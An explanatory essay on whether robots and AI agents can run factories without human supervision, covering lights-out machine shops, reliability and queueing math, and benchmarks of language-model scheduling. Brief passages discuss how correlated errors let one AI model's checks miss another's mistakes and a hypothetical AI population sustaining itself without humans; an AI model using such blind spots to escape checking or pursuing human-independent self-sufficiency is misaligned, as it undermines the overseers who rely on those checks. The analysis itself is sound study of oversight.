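# Whether robots and AI systems can run production without human supervision, and what limits them

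## What it would mean for machines to run production on their own

Unattended production means machines keep making goods with nobody there to run them. Factories have had some of it for more than a century. Today some plants run through the night or the weekend with nobody on the floor, which is called lights-out production. Engineers are now also testing AI agents (language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using software or machine controls) on parts of the planning.

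How far machines can run production on their own is disputed. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) quotes a US defence report's statement that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level", and applies it to manufacturing. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (2025) grades industrial systems from 0 (no automation) to 5 (autonomy) and describes fully autonomous ones as "largely unrealized". Some AI researchers, however, expect machines to keep a whole industrial base running without people within a decade or so. Much of the disagreement is about what "without people" means.

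### A machine shop in Minnesota

Precision Tool Technologies, in Brainerd, Minnesota, makes tooling for manufacturing eyeglass lenses. According to Modern Machine Shop, a trade magazine, its owner, Jim Goerges, staffs the shop for one shift, five days a week, but aims to keep the machines producing all 168 hours of the week. The shop has four computer-controlled lathes and two five-axis machining centres, which can reach nearly every face of a part. Bar feeders supply all six machines with fresh metal, so handling and machine control continue overnight with nobody there.

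People do much of the remaining work by day. They fill the bar feeders and write programs with tool paths that break the waste metal into fine chips, because long chips tangle. Goerges set the broad schedule, with repeating optical work at night and at weekends and short jobs for new customers during staffed hours. Changeover, which means setting up machines for the next product, also has to happen during staffed hours.

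The plan nearly failed because of maintenance. Coolant levels drop a lot between Friday night and Monday morning, and workers usually top up the tanks with buckets. Precision Tool tried hoses on timers, then a system based on indoor sprinklers, but coolant spilled onto the floor. The shop finally mounted an optical sensor at each tank, and had to design a separate bracket for every machine. A low reading now triggers a refill from a central set of valves.

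That leaves exceptions, the situations the normal procedure does not cover. When a machine stops unexpectedly, a monitoring system emails the staff, who check the shop's cameras on their phones. Usually somebody then has to drive in. Jared Goerges, the owner's son, who lives closest, made only a few such trips in a year, one because chips had built up and the others because a bar feeder had run empty.

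A shop like this also needs someone to inspect parts, buy metal and tools, and take responsibility for the safety of a building full of unattended machinery. Even firms with far more money struggle to automate inspection. In *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, FANUC, the Japanese robot maker, describes its own plant as automated "from input to output", but on the same page it lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the processes it still finds difficult to automate.

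Engineers often divide all this work into the layers of an "automation pyramid". *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* (2024) puts sensors and motors at the bottom, then controllers, supervision and production planning, with the business as a whole at the top. At Precision Tool, machines do most of the work in the bottom two layers and some in the third. But people are still needed near the bottom as well as higher up, since one of the jobs that brings a man in at the weekend is putting a metal bar into a feeder.

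### Four claims in one

Somebody who says that machines cannot operate without humans may mean any of four things, and different facts would refute each.

1. Machines cannot do the physical work. To refute this, robots would have to complete the actual tasks of a plant, on parts as varied as real parts are, within the cycle time (the time a station has to finish one unit), for shifts on end and with nobody stepping in.
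2. Machines cannot schedule the work. The counterexample would be software that decides which job runs on which machine and when, redoes the plan after a breakdown or a rush order, and does this at least as well as human planners, with nobody repairing the plan before it reaches the floor.
3. Machines cannot supervise themselves. Here one would need a system that detects its own errors, corrects them and stops when it should, including for faults that no engineer listed beforehand.
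4. Machines cannot keep going without people elsewhere in the supply chain. Only a chain of production that ran from the mine and the power station to the finished machine and its spare parts, with no human labour anywhere in it, would refute this.

Doing the work and deciding on it are separate functions, even in a household gadget. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) points out that any vacuum cleaner already vacuums. A robotic one replaces the owner's decision about when and where to vacuum.

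Each of the four claims is that machines cannot do something, so one well-documented counterexample is enough to refute it. A counterexample would not show that machines do it often or cheaply. Liability is separate from all four claims, because the law determines who is responsible if, for example, an unattended lathe burns down a building.

### Automation, autonomy and the broken tool

An automated machine carries out steps that people specified in advance, while an autonomous machine chooses its own actions towards a goal, including in situations that nobody specified. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. They write that automated systems do handle variation, but that designers typically anticipate it and build in the responses. A welding robot can rely on feedback to correct its motion because engineers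 designed the robot and the surrounding factory together.

A machining cell that stops at the first broken tool might run for about fifty hours over a weekend with nobody in the building. By the textbook's distinction it is still automated, however long it runs, because a programmer anticipated the broken tool and specified the response. *Mastering Lights‑Out Automation* describes such a stop in one tool shop, where the control monitors the load on the spindle and the program halts the machine when the load is zero, which means the tool has broken.

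*The Start Button Problem* (2025) uses a different test, taken from the philosophers Johnson and Verdicchio. Under this test, a system is automated if its whole course of execution is fixed in advance, and autonomous if the course is settled in real time, depending on inputs from the environment. The paper describes an imagined car factory whose robots adapt the design when a part is missing, and classes it as autonomous. But the weekend cell would also count as autonomous, since whether it goes on cutting depends on a sensor reading, and so would a thermostat. It seems better to ask whether somebody specified the response.

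Better preparation makes an unattended run longer without making it more autonomous. Focused on Machining, another shop, probed its tools for breakage after each part and loaded spares so that the job could continue if one was lost. These precautions are useful, but they are still responses prepared in advance. Autonomy would begin if the cell determined that this batch of steel was harder than usual, slowed the cut, and reordered the remaining jobs to suit the tools it had left.

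In practice, a person usually supplies the autonomy that an automated machine lacks. In Michigan Public's *Lights-Out Machining* (2011), the shop owner Corey Greenwald is at the beach when he gets an email that a machine has stopped. He can look at it through a camera, log in, diagnose the fault, and recalculate and reload the program, but he cannot press start remotely, so someone has to go in. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the same division of labour in general terms, with controllers automating production while qualified staff supervise and coordinate.

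Writers disagree about whether autonomy is the far end of automation. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* puts the two on one sliding scale. Kaber, as summarised by Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, treats autonomy as a different property with three conditions: viability, independence and self-governance. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, call the single scale a myth. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. This distinction fits factories well. The weekend cell is fairly self-sufficient until Monday but hardly self-directed. An AI agent that plans a plant's whole week may be quite self-directed but unable to refill a coolant tank.

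### Machines that watch themselves

Machine self-supervision is the ability of a system, or of another machine supervising it, to detect errors, correct them and decide when to stop. (Self-supervised learning, a method of training neural networks, is unrelated.) Machines have long been able to detect errors and stop. Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka* recounts that the power loom Sakichi Toyoda completed in 1897 stopped automatically when the weft thread broke or ran out. A later model also stopped when a warp thread broke. Because the looms no longer needed constant watching, one operator could run several.

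The loom detected two faults but corrected neither. FANUC's Tsukuba plant goes further, because when a vision sensor there fails to find a workpiece, the cell repeats the process without stopping the line. Faults that nobody anticipated remain a problem, and managers tend to underrate how many of them their staff fix. Dan Hogge, who runs a machine shop in South Carolina, found this out when he began sending people home. The magazine article *From Aggravation to Lights-Out Production* summarizes his experience as "Shops do not realize how much they rely on operators." A switch on a bar feeder would occasionally fail to trip, an operator would see that the lathe was idle and clear the error in a minute or two, and hardly anyone registered the problem. At night the same fault left the lathe idle for hours. Any one process could have eight to ten such rare faults, and the shop took about six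 months to find and remove them.

Toyota also claims that machines "can't evolve any further on their own" and that only people can carry out *kaizen*, the steady improvement of a process. This is company philosophy and isn't based on an experiment. It also concerns improvement rather than supervision, since a plant could in principle run unattended for years without getting any better.

### People in, on and out of the loop

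Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the control loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot take its next step until that person acts or approves. A person on the loop watches the machine run and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody is watching, or when nobody could step in soon enough to matter. Greenwald takes all three roles in a weekend. He is out of the loop when he swims while his machine cuts, on the loop when he checks the camera, and in the loop when the machine has stopped and he has to press the start button.

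The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the computer a job to carry out. In the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5, it acts if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the person afterwards. At level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

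Going from level 5 to level 6 roughly means moving the human from in the loop to on the loop, which changes the human's job a good deal. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with very high responsibility and "very little to do".

But a single automation level per system is too crude for a factory. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allows each its own level. Precision Tool's alarm system would score high on gathering information and close to zero on carrying out repairs.

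### The removal test

A blunter measure is how much output would fall if every human left. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set out this test with three thresholds in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026. Let Y be the output of people and machines together, M the output of the machines alone, and H the output of the people alone. Removing the people then reduces output by a fraction 1 − M/Y, and removing the machines reduces it by 1 − H/Y.

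- Adequacy: M is greater than zero. Some output continues without people, however slow and poor.
- Parity: M is greater than H. Taking away the machines would hurt more than taking away the people.
- Supremacy: M is greater than Y. Output rises when the people go.

The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines multiply each other's work. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people, because the tractors would sit idle. Farming therefore fails to reach even adequacy, and Cotra thinks the same is true of every major sector of the economy. Chess is her example of supremacy, because a human partner who overrules the computer only makes it play worse.

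A plant can therefore need very little human labour and still stop without it. Some of Hogge's jobs drop finished parts into a carousel that is full after four hours. An employee stops in, empties it, and gets another four hours of production. If that visit takes five minutes, human labour comes to about 2% of the running time, but without it production stops after four hours. The standard measure of automation does not capture this dependence. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the definition of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, which divides the number of functions that run automatically by the number of all functions. A line with a hundred functions, each of which needs the one before it, scores 99% when machines perform ninety-nine of them, even though its output without people is zero.

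The answer also depends on how long people are absent and how much of the wider economy runs without them. Precision Tool can run unattended from Friday to Monday, but not for a month, because its bar feeders would run out. A plant that could run for a month would still depend on people to mine ore, make spare parts and keep the power on. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra describes the limiting case, a population of AI systems with enough robots, chip plants and power stations to keep copying itself if every human died. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, doubts that this is near. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he argues that robots may do 99% of many tasks and still need a person for the last 1%, as with Hogge's carousel, and that this person has to be on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile.

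### What kinds of evidence there are

Hardly anyone will run the removal test on purpose. Cotra notes that nobody would hand research over to machines that were only barely adequate at it, so the moment they became adequate could pass unnoticed. Similarly, a factory owner with orders to fill will send someone in to load the bar feeder. The evidence on whether machines can run production alone is therefore mostly indirect.

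Engineers can use reliability and control theory to calculate how rare faults must be for a line to run for a given time with nobody there. For example, if eight of Hogge's faults each stop a process one night in twenty, the probability that it gets through a night is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about two-thirds. This kind of calculation holds for any plant that fits its assumptions, but finding out whether a given plant does requires observation.

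Robot trials test the physical work, and the measures that matter are the success rate, the speed and how often somebody had to step in. Scheduling benchmarks allow a fair comparison between methods, but only on disturbances that the researchers chose. In self-supervision experiments, the researchers know where the errors are and can count how many a system catches. Case reports of AI agents running a shop or a software project come closer to the whole job, including contradictory orders and awkward customers, but each covers a single case.

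Working plants and remotely supervised fleets show how many people remain and what they do, though much of this evidence comes from companies' own accounts. Studies of human supervisors examine whether the person on the loop would catch the error, which the defence report's sentence does not address. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory work, at least for AI agents. Of the 88 publications on industrial agents that Henkel and colleagues reviewed, 75% described prototypes or early validation and 9.1% offered evidence from deployment. For the supply chain as a whole there are only forecasts, because nobody has tested running a mine, a chip plant and a power station without people.

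## What reliability and control theory say about unattended operation

The calculation for Hogge's eight faults follows a general rule that engineers call Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody retries a failed step, then the whole job succeeds with probability p^n.

A job made up of many steps can be fairly unreliable even when each step is very reliable. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, all of them succeed in about 90% of runs. If each of twenty stations on a production line works correctly 99% of the time, about 82% of units come through without a fault, so nearly one unit in five is faulty.

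In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the rule to calculate how long a run can be before the chance of completing it drops to some level s. The limit is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the reliability of each step. For a 50% chance of completion, a run can have 69 steps at 99% reliability, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the run about ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

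The rule holds only if p stays constant, which may not be true of AI agents. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine older language models on artificial tasks of varying length. Success followed the p^n shape in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step fell within long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. One cause may be that models do worse when they can see their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did later on, though this did not happen with models that reason before answering.

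Other results fit the compounding rule less well. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, below the 33.0% that compounding its score on short tasks would give. But the ten models in that study averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, above the roughly 34% that the same calculation gives.

The rule also fails when faults cluster. If one bad batch of steel causes ten stops in one night, the average fault rate is the same as if the stops were spread out, but the shop has many more nights without a fault. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a similar pattern: runs tend to either go well or fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

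### Buffers, retries and spare machines

On a real production line, one failure rarely stops everything. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes a line as machines in series with buffers, or stocks of parts, between them. Without buffers, one stopped machine soon idles its neighbours. If twenty machines each run 99% of the time and any stop halts them all, the line runs about 82% of the time. With very large buffers, each machine can keep working through its neighbours' stops, and output gets close to 99% of the maximum. However, large buffers take up floor space, tie up money in stock, and make parts take longer to get through the line.

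Retries can help even more. A station that succeeds 99% of the time, detects its failures and tries once more succeeds 99.99% of the time, which raises the success rate of the line of twenty stations from 82% to 99.8%. This assumes that the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. That holds if a part lay at an awkward angle and has since shifted, but not if a bar feeder has run empty. The calculation for spare machines also assumes that failures are independent. Two lathes that each run all night without failing 95% of the time will both fail on only one night in 400, unless something like a power cut stops them together.

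*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses voting to keep language models accurate over a very long task. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With twenty disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single model with a 1% error rate per move would typically go wrong after about a hundred. The paper instead assigns each move to a separate agent and samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right move wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

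Mittal calls the eventual collapse of long runs a mathematical certainty, but that is true only if errors go uncorrected along the way. The million-step run, which used voting to correct errors, is a counterexample. Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one and someone has already divided the task into suitable steps. It is also limited in physical work because a lathe can't cut the same bar ten times and keep the most common result, although a controller can compare ten candidate tool paths before running one.

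### How often somebody has to come

For staffing, what matters is the number of interventions:

interventions per shift = cycles per shift × failure rate × share of failures the machine cannot fix itself

A robot with a 30-second cycle runs 960 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of them go wrong and the robot recovers from nine failures in ten, somebody has to step in about once a shift (0.96 times on average). If a robot trial counts only attempts completed without an intervention as successes, its success rate already combines the failure rate and the recovery rate, and in this example it would be 99.9%.

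At that rate, the same robot would need help about seven times over a 60-hour weekend. To have a 95% chance of running from Friday to Monday without help, it could have no more than one unrecovered failure in roughly 140,000 cycles on average. A plant that keeps one person on call can tolerate far more frequent failures, so the next step is to work out how many machines that person can look after.

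### How many machines one person can supervise

If each machine calls for help λ times per hour on average, and each call takes s hours of a person's time, then N machines take up Nλs hours of that person's time every hour. This cannot exceed one, so the supervision ratio (machines per supervisor) has a ceiling of 1/(λs). If each machine calls once per eight-hour shift (λ = 0.125) and each call takes six minutes (s = 0.1), the ceiling is 80 machines.

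Robotics researchers use nearly the same formula under the name "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines it as the sum of neglect time and interaction time, divided by interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far. Fan-out in the example above is 81, because it also counts the robot that the person is attending to. Measured figures are often much lower. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study in which people directed simulated robots on a search, and the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight.

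Queues keep the number of machines one person can tend in practice below the ceiling of 80. At exactly 80, the person would have to be busy every minute, which is possible only if a machine is always waiting. Modern Machine Shop's *Multiple Machine Operation* gives the simplest case, in which two machines finish together and one stands idle while the only operator loads the other. Engineers call this machine interference. A planner could schedule around calls that came at fixed times, but breakdowns are random. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) found that research had moved from fixed timings towards random ones.

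*Machine-repairmen problem*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, gives formulas for cases where breakdowns and repair times are random. With the figures above and 80 machines, about 73 are running on average. A stopped machine is down for about 44 minutes, including six for the repair. With 60 machines, the downtime falls to about 19 minutes.

Sharing supervisors recovers much of the loss. In the notes' example, a plant has 60 machines and ten repairers, whose time limits output to 40 parts a day. If each repairer is assigned six machines, the plant makes 35.3 parts a day, because some repairers are idle while others have a queue. If all ten share all 60 machines, it makes 39.7.

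All this assumes that machines call for help independently of one another, but a storm or a bad software update can make them all call at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a United States where every car drives itself and an emergency produces 147,000 simultaneous requests for 19,072 remote drivers. Clustered calls increase the number of operators a fleet needs without necessarily making it uneconomical. In *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis needs at most one operator per vehicle, even when calls arrive 500 at a time.

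The value of s may not stay constant either. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI system that passes difficult cases to people. It assumes that those people never tire, but suggests that a growing backlog could make them less accurate. One of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" is that people lose practice at a job they rarely have to do.

### Ashby's law and the unexpected fault

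These formulas count failures but don't distinguish between kinds of failure. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), addressed those differences in his law of requisite variety. It holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances calling for different ones. If two faults need different remedies and the controller treats them alike, at least one of them gets the wrong remedy. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a robot that has to install four types of screw, and so must be able to tell at least four situations apart and act differently in each.

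The law also sets a minimum on how many different outcomes get through. With sixteen such disturbances and four responses, the controller can at best reduce sixteen outcomes to four. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes this in logarithms as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. It notes that people often quote the law without K, which makes it false in general. For example, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using just two actions, moving about more or less.

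*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) illustrates the range of defences with a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell blocks most blows without distinguishing between them, while the fencer wears no armour and has to read and parry each attack. Lights-out shops mostly use the tortoise's type of defence. Uniform bar stock, rigid fixtures and repeat jobs at night keep disturbances away from the machine, so it needs few responses.

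Exceptions are the disturbances that get past the shell, and a simple machining cell can respond to them only by stopping. Stopping is adequate for a great many faults if the aim is to avoid scrap and fires, but for hardly any if the aim is to keep producing. The same cell can therefore satisfy Ashby's law for safety and fail it for output. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) warns that much also depends on how one counts disturbances and responses. For example, a part can lie at countless angles, but a robot that measures the angle and turns its gripper to match handles them all with one rule.

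A fixed program has only the responses somebody gave it, and nobody can list every exception in advance. This does not show that machines will always need people, because a general-purpose learner can add to its responses. Ashby held this view too. His *Design for a Brain*, in a passage quoted on the web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, describes a mechanism that tends to adapt to whatever environment acts on it.

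The reply seems right about Ashby's law, which concerns the number of responses available, whether a person or a machine supplies them. People also have a limited number. But a new plan is useless if no arm in the cell can reach the jam, and learning by trial may ruin a spindle. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and argues that only what it will do counts towards Ashby's law. For example, an AI agent might be able to work out that the coolant is low but never check.

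### When worker and checker share a fault

A machine has to detect a fault before it can respond to it. A second machine can check the first, but it catches fewer errors when both share the same fault. Suppose the first machine makes an error on 2% of units and an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors. Then 0.2% of units have undetected errors. Now suppose half the errors come from a shared fault, such as a wrong dimension in a drawing both machines use. The checker misses all of those errors, which affect 1% of units, and a tenth of the rest, which affect another 0.1%. In total, 1.1% of units have undetected errors, five and a half times as many as before.

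Adding checkers of the same kind barely helps when they share a fault. A second checker, independent of the first except for that fault, would cut 0.2% to 0.02% in the first case but 1.1% only to 1.01% in the second. Checking the parts against something else, such as the customer's own sample, would be better.

Shared faults are common in software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the Knight-Leveson experiment of 1986, in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake caused most of the joint failures.

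*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models, too, share errors, especially when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A plant that uses one capable model to check another's work may therefore miss the errors they share.

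*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that among ten AI judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and that the ten together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n judges with average correlation r, gives the same figure and implies that even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. A checker with shared faults is still useful, since in the worked example it cuts the errors that slip through from 2% to 1.1%, but a plant that had planned for 0.2% would have more than five times the errors it expected.

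### What theory cannot settle

None of these formulas requires a person. The machine-repair model represents the repairer only as a repair rate, so output would be the same if a robot restarted stopped machines at that rate, although the robot would itself sometimes break down and need repair. A line can also run indefinitely without being perfect. A machine that fails every hundred hours, and that another machine repairs within an hour, runs 99% of the time. Finding the best schedule is as computationally hard for human planners as it is for software.

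Reliability and control theory give the failure rate, the recovery rate and the independence between worker and checker that a plant would need for a given unattended run. They do not prove that production will always need people.

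## Tests of machine scheduling

When a lathe breaks down, a person or a program must decide which jobs wait and which go ahead on the machines that still work. Researchers study such decisions through the job-shop problem, in which each job consists of operations in a fixed order. Every operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and a machine can work on only one job at a time. A schedule gives each operation a start time. The usual goal is to minimize the makespan, the time when the last job ends.

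The problem has many variants. In a flexible job shop, an operation can run on any of several machines. In a dynamic job shop, orders arrive and machines fail while the schedule is running.

### Two jobs and a breakdown

Suppose job A needs machine 1 for three hours and then machine 2 for two hours. Job B needs machine 1 for one hour and then machine 2 for four hours. If A goes first, machine 2 is idle until hour 3, then finishes A at hour 5 and B at hour 9. If B goes first, machine 2 starts at hour 1 and finishes B at hour 5 and A at hour 7. No schedule can finish both jobs in less than seven hours, because machine 2 has six hours of work to do and neither job can reach it before hour 1.

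The shop starts B first, but machine 2 fails at hour 2 and comes back at hour 5. B has completed one of its four hours on that machine, and we assume this work is not lost. If machine 2 finishes B before taking A, B ends at hour 8 and A at hour 10. If it takes A first, A ends at hour 7 and B at hour 10. The makespan is ten hours either way, so minimizing it gives no reason to prefer one customer over the other.

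A different objective would determine which goes first. The finishing times add up to 17 hours with A first and 18 with B first, which favours A. But if the shop weights each finishing time by the customer's importance, B should go first when its customer has more than one and a half times the weight of A's. These weights can't be calculated from the processing times, so they have to come from a person or from a system that has information about the customers.

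### Why a hard problem still has good answers

*Starjob* (Abgaryan, Cazenave and Harutyunyan, 2025) cites a 1976 proof that the job-shop problem is NP-hard with more than two machines. This means nobody knows a method that finds the best schedule for every shop without the computing time growing extremely fast as shops get larger, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. If ten jobs all visit ten machines, each machine could process the jobs in about 3.6 million different orders, which gives roughly 4 × 10^65 combinations for the whole shop, although many of them are impossible to carry out.

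NP-hardness matters less in practice than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases and the very best schedule, while a planner needs a good schedule for one particular shop. Planners can often prove that a schedule is good without finding the best one. The argument about machine 2's six hours of work gives a lower bound on the makespan, and a schedule 3% above a lower bound is at most 3% longer than the best. *APEX* (Grumbach and Görlitz, 2026) cites Da Col and Teppan's tests of solvers on job shops with up to a million operations.

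### Rules, solvers and training

The simplest scheduler is a dispatching rule. Whenever a machine becomes free, software computes a priority for each job waiting there and starts the highest. Under the rule "shortest processing time", machine 1 runs B before A because B takes one hour there and A takes three, which gives the seven-hour schedule. Other rules favour the job with the most work left or the most operations left. Dispatching rules require almost no computing, and a breakdown doesn't require a new plan because the software applies the same rule when the next machine becomes free.

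However, such rules give little or no weight to what happens later. *ReflecSched* (Cao and Yuan, 2025) gives a small example in which a greedy scheduler puts an operation on machine 2 because it will finish there 0.05 time units sooner than on machine 1. A later operation then has to wait for machine 2, and the makespan rises from 6.51 to 7.51.

A constraint solver avoids this by searching through whole schedules. Its input is a list of conditions, such as "this operation cannot start before that one ends". With the two jobs above, and no breakdown, the search could go like this:

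1. The solver tries A before B on machine 1 and finds the nine-hour schedule.
2. It now looks only for schedules shorter than nine hours. With A first, machine 2 cannot start before hour 3 and has six hours of work, so the solver discards every schedule of this kind without building it.
3. It tries B before A and finds the seven-hour schedule.
4. It looks for anything shorter than seven hours. Machine 2 cannot start before hour 1, so there is nothing, and the solver has proved that seven is the best.

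On large problems, the solver often runs out of time before step 4 and returns the best schedule it has found. Abgaryan and colleagues gave Google's OR-Tools solver up to five minutes per problem and did not assume its schedules were optimal for problems larger than about ten jobs on ten machines.

After a breakdown, the software reschedules by leaving the operations that have already happened unchanged, adding the machine's downtime as a constraint, and solving the problem again. In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, a review of machine learning for factory control, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) point out that good results from this approach depend on how accurately the constraints describe the plant.

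Other methods start from a quick schedule and improve it. Grumbach and Görlitz measured how much the extra computing improves schedules on 19 standard job-shop problems, the largest with 50 jobs on 20 machines. A single pass of their schedule builder took about 0.02 seconds and produced makespans 16.8% above the best that any method in the study found. Their best search method took about 20 seconds and came within 1.1%. Standard evolutionary algorithms, which create new schedules from good ones, came within about 7% in roughly a second. On flow shops, where every job visits the machines in the same order, one of these standard algorithms gave the best results. The study did not include a constraint solver, and its best result for a problem may not be the true optimum.

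Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before it is used to schedule real production. In a simulated shop, a neural network picks each operation in turn based on the shop's current state, and the training program rewards choices that lead to short makespans. After training on many simulated shops, the network can make each choice quickly. Training needs a realistic simulator, though, and Bahrpeyma and Reichelt warn that a large change to the plant may require retraining.

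### Language models that write the schedule themselves

A language model can write out a schedule as text. Abgaryan and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to do this without special training, and mostly got general advice on how to solve the problem. They then trained it on about 130,000 random problems to imitate schedules produced by OR-Tools. The trained model wrote 20 schedules for each test problem. A program discarded those that broke a condition, and the shortest remaining schedule counted as the result.

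The comparison covered four dispatching rules and L2D, a reinforcement-learning scheduler from 2020. The test problems came from two standard collections, Taillard and DMU, and ranged from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 50 jobs on 20 machines. The figures show how far the average makespan exceeded the best known.

| Method | Taillard | DMU |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest processing time | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Most work remaining | 55.3% | 57.3% |
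| Due date relative to work remaining | 46.8% | 52.0% |
| Most operations remaining | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| L2D | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Trained Llama 3.1, best of 20 | 21.7% | 22.1% |

The language model did best on both collections, but its makespans were more than a fifth above the best known. It also had twenty tries at each problem. Each try took about 217 seconds on the largest problem, so twenty in a row would take over an hour. The comparison leaves out OR-Tools, the solver that supplied the training answers, and a plant that can run it would have little reason to use the model instead.

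Newer general-purpose models can do some scheduling without special training. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 of them on problems described in ordinary language, without tools, a solver or written working. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 98.1% of 262 job shops, which ranged from 6 jobs on 6 machines to 100 jobs on 100 machines. The next best model produced valid schedules for 45.8%, and seven models produced none.

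A valid job-shop schedule is easy to produce, because running the jobs one after another is always valid, though it leaves every other machine idle. Across all problem types in the test, half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within 10.5% of the best known result. The average gap was 741%, so a few of the others must have been very poor. On 700 projects whose tasks compete for shared resources, only about 37% of its schedules were valid.

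The wording of the problems also mattered. Sharma and Sharma renamed the jobs and machines in 470 problems, rephrased the sentences and shuffled their order, without changing the underlying problems. GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules dropped from 84.0% to 61.5%. A solver would not be affected, since it gets the same numbers either way.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested rescheduling in *DScheLLM*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model on disruptions in small shops, then gave it 30 disrupted versions of a classic problem with six jobs and six machines. Each version had one change, such as a cancelled job or a machine out for maintenance. The model's new schedule was valid in 22 cases and optimal in 14.

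Eight impossible schedules out of 30 would cause problems on a shop floor, but a short program can catch them before they are used. It can confirm that no two jobs overlap on a machine and that every job's operations run in order, which is much easier than finding the best schedule. If a schedule fails the check, the system can pass the problem to a solver.

### Language models that choose or write rules

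Cao and Yuan studied why direct scheduling goes wrong. They removed fixed information, such as job structures and machine data, from the prompt. This cut over 70% of the text, but the schedules were about as long as before, even with a model of 685 billion parameters. When they told a model which dispatching rule was best for a problem, it still did worse than the rule alone. The models also chose the operation that would finish soonest about 80 to 90% of the time.

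Their own system, ReflecSched, uses the language model differently. After each disruption, a simulator plays out possible continuations, choosing at random from 24 combinations of dispatching rules at every step. The model reads the best and worst of these runs and writes a short note on why they differed, for example that one machine should stay free for a later job. It then follows the note until the next disruption.

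On 38 dynamic, flexible job shops, the best version of ReflecSched produced makespans that averaged 6.09% above the shortest found in the study. The best of five rival methods, a reinforcement-learning scheduler, averaged 10.45% above. The advantage was less consistent on a second set, which Cao and Yuan derived from ten standard problems. On that set, ReflecSched beat the reinforcement-learning scheduler with only two of the five language models they tried.

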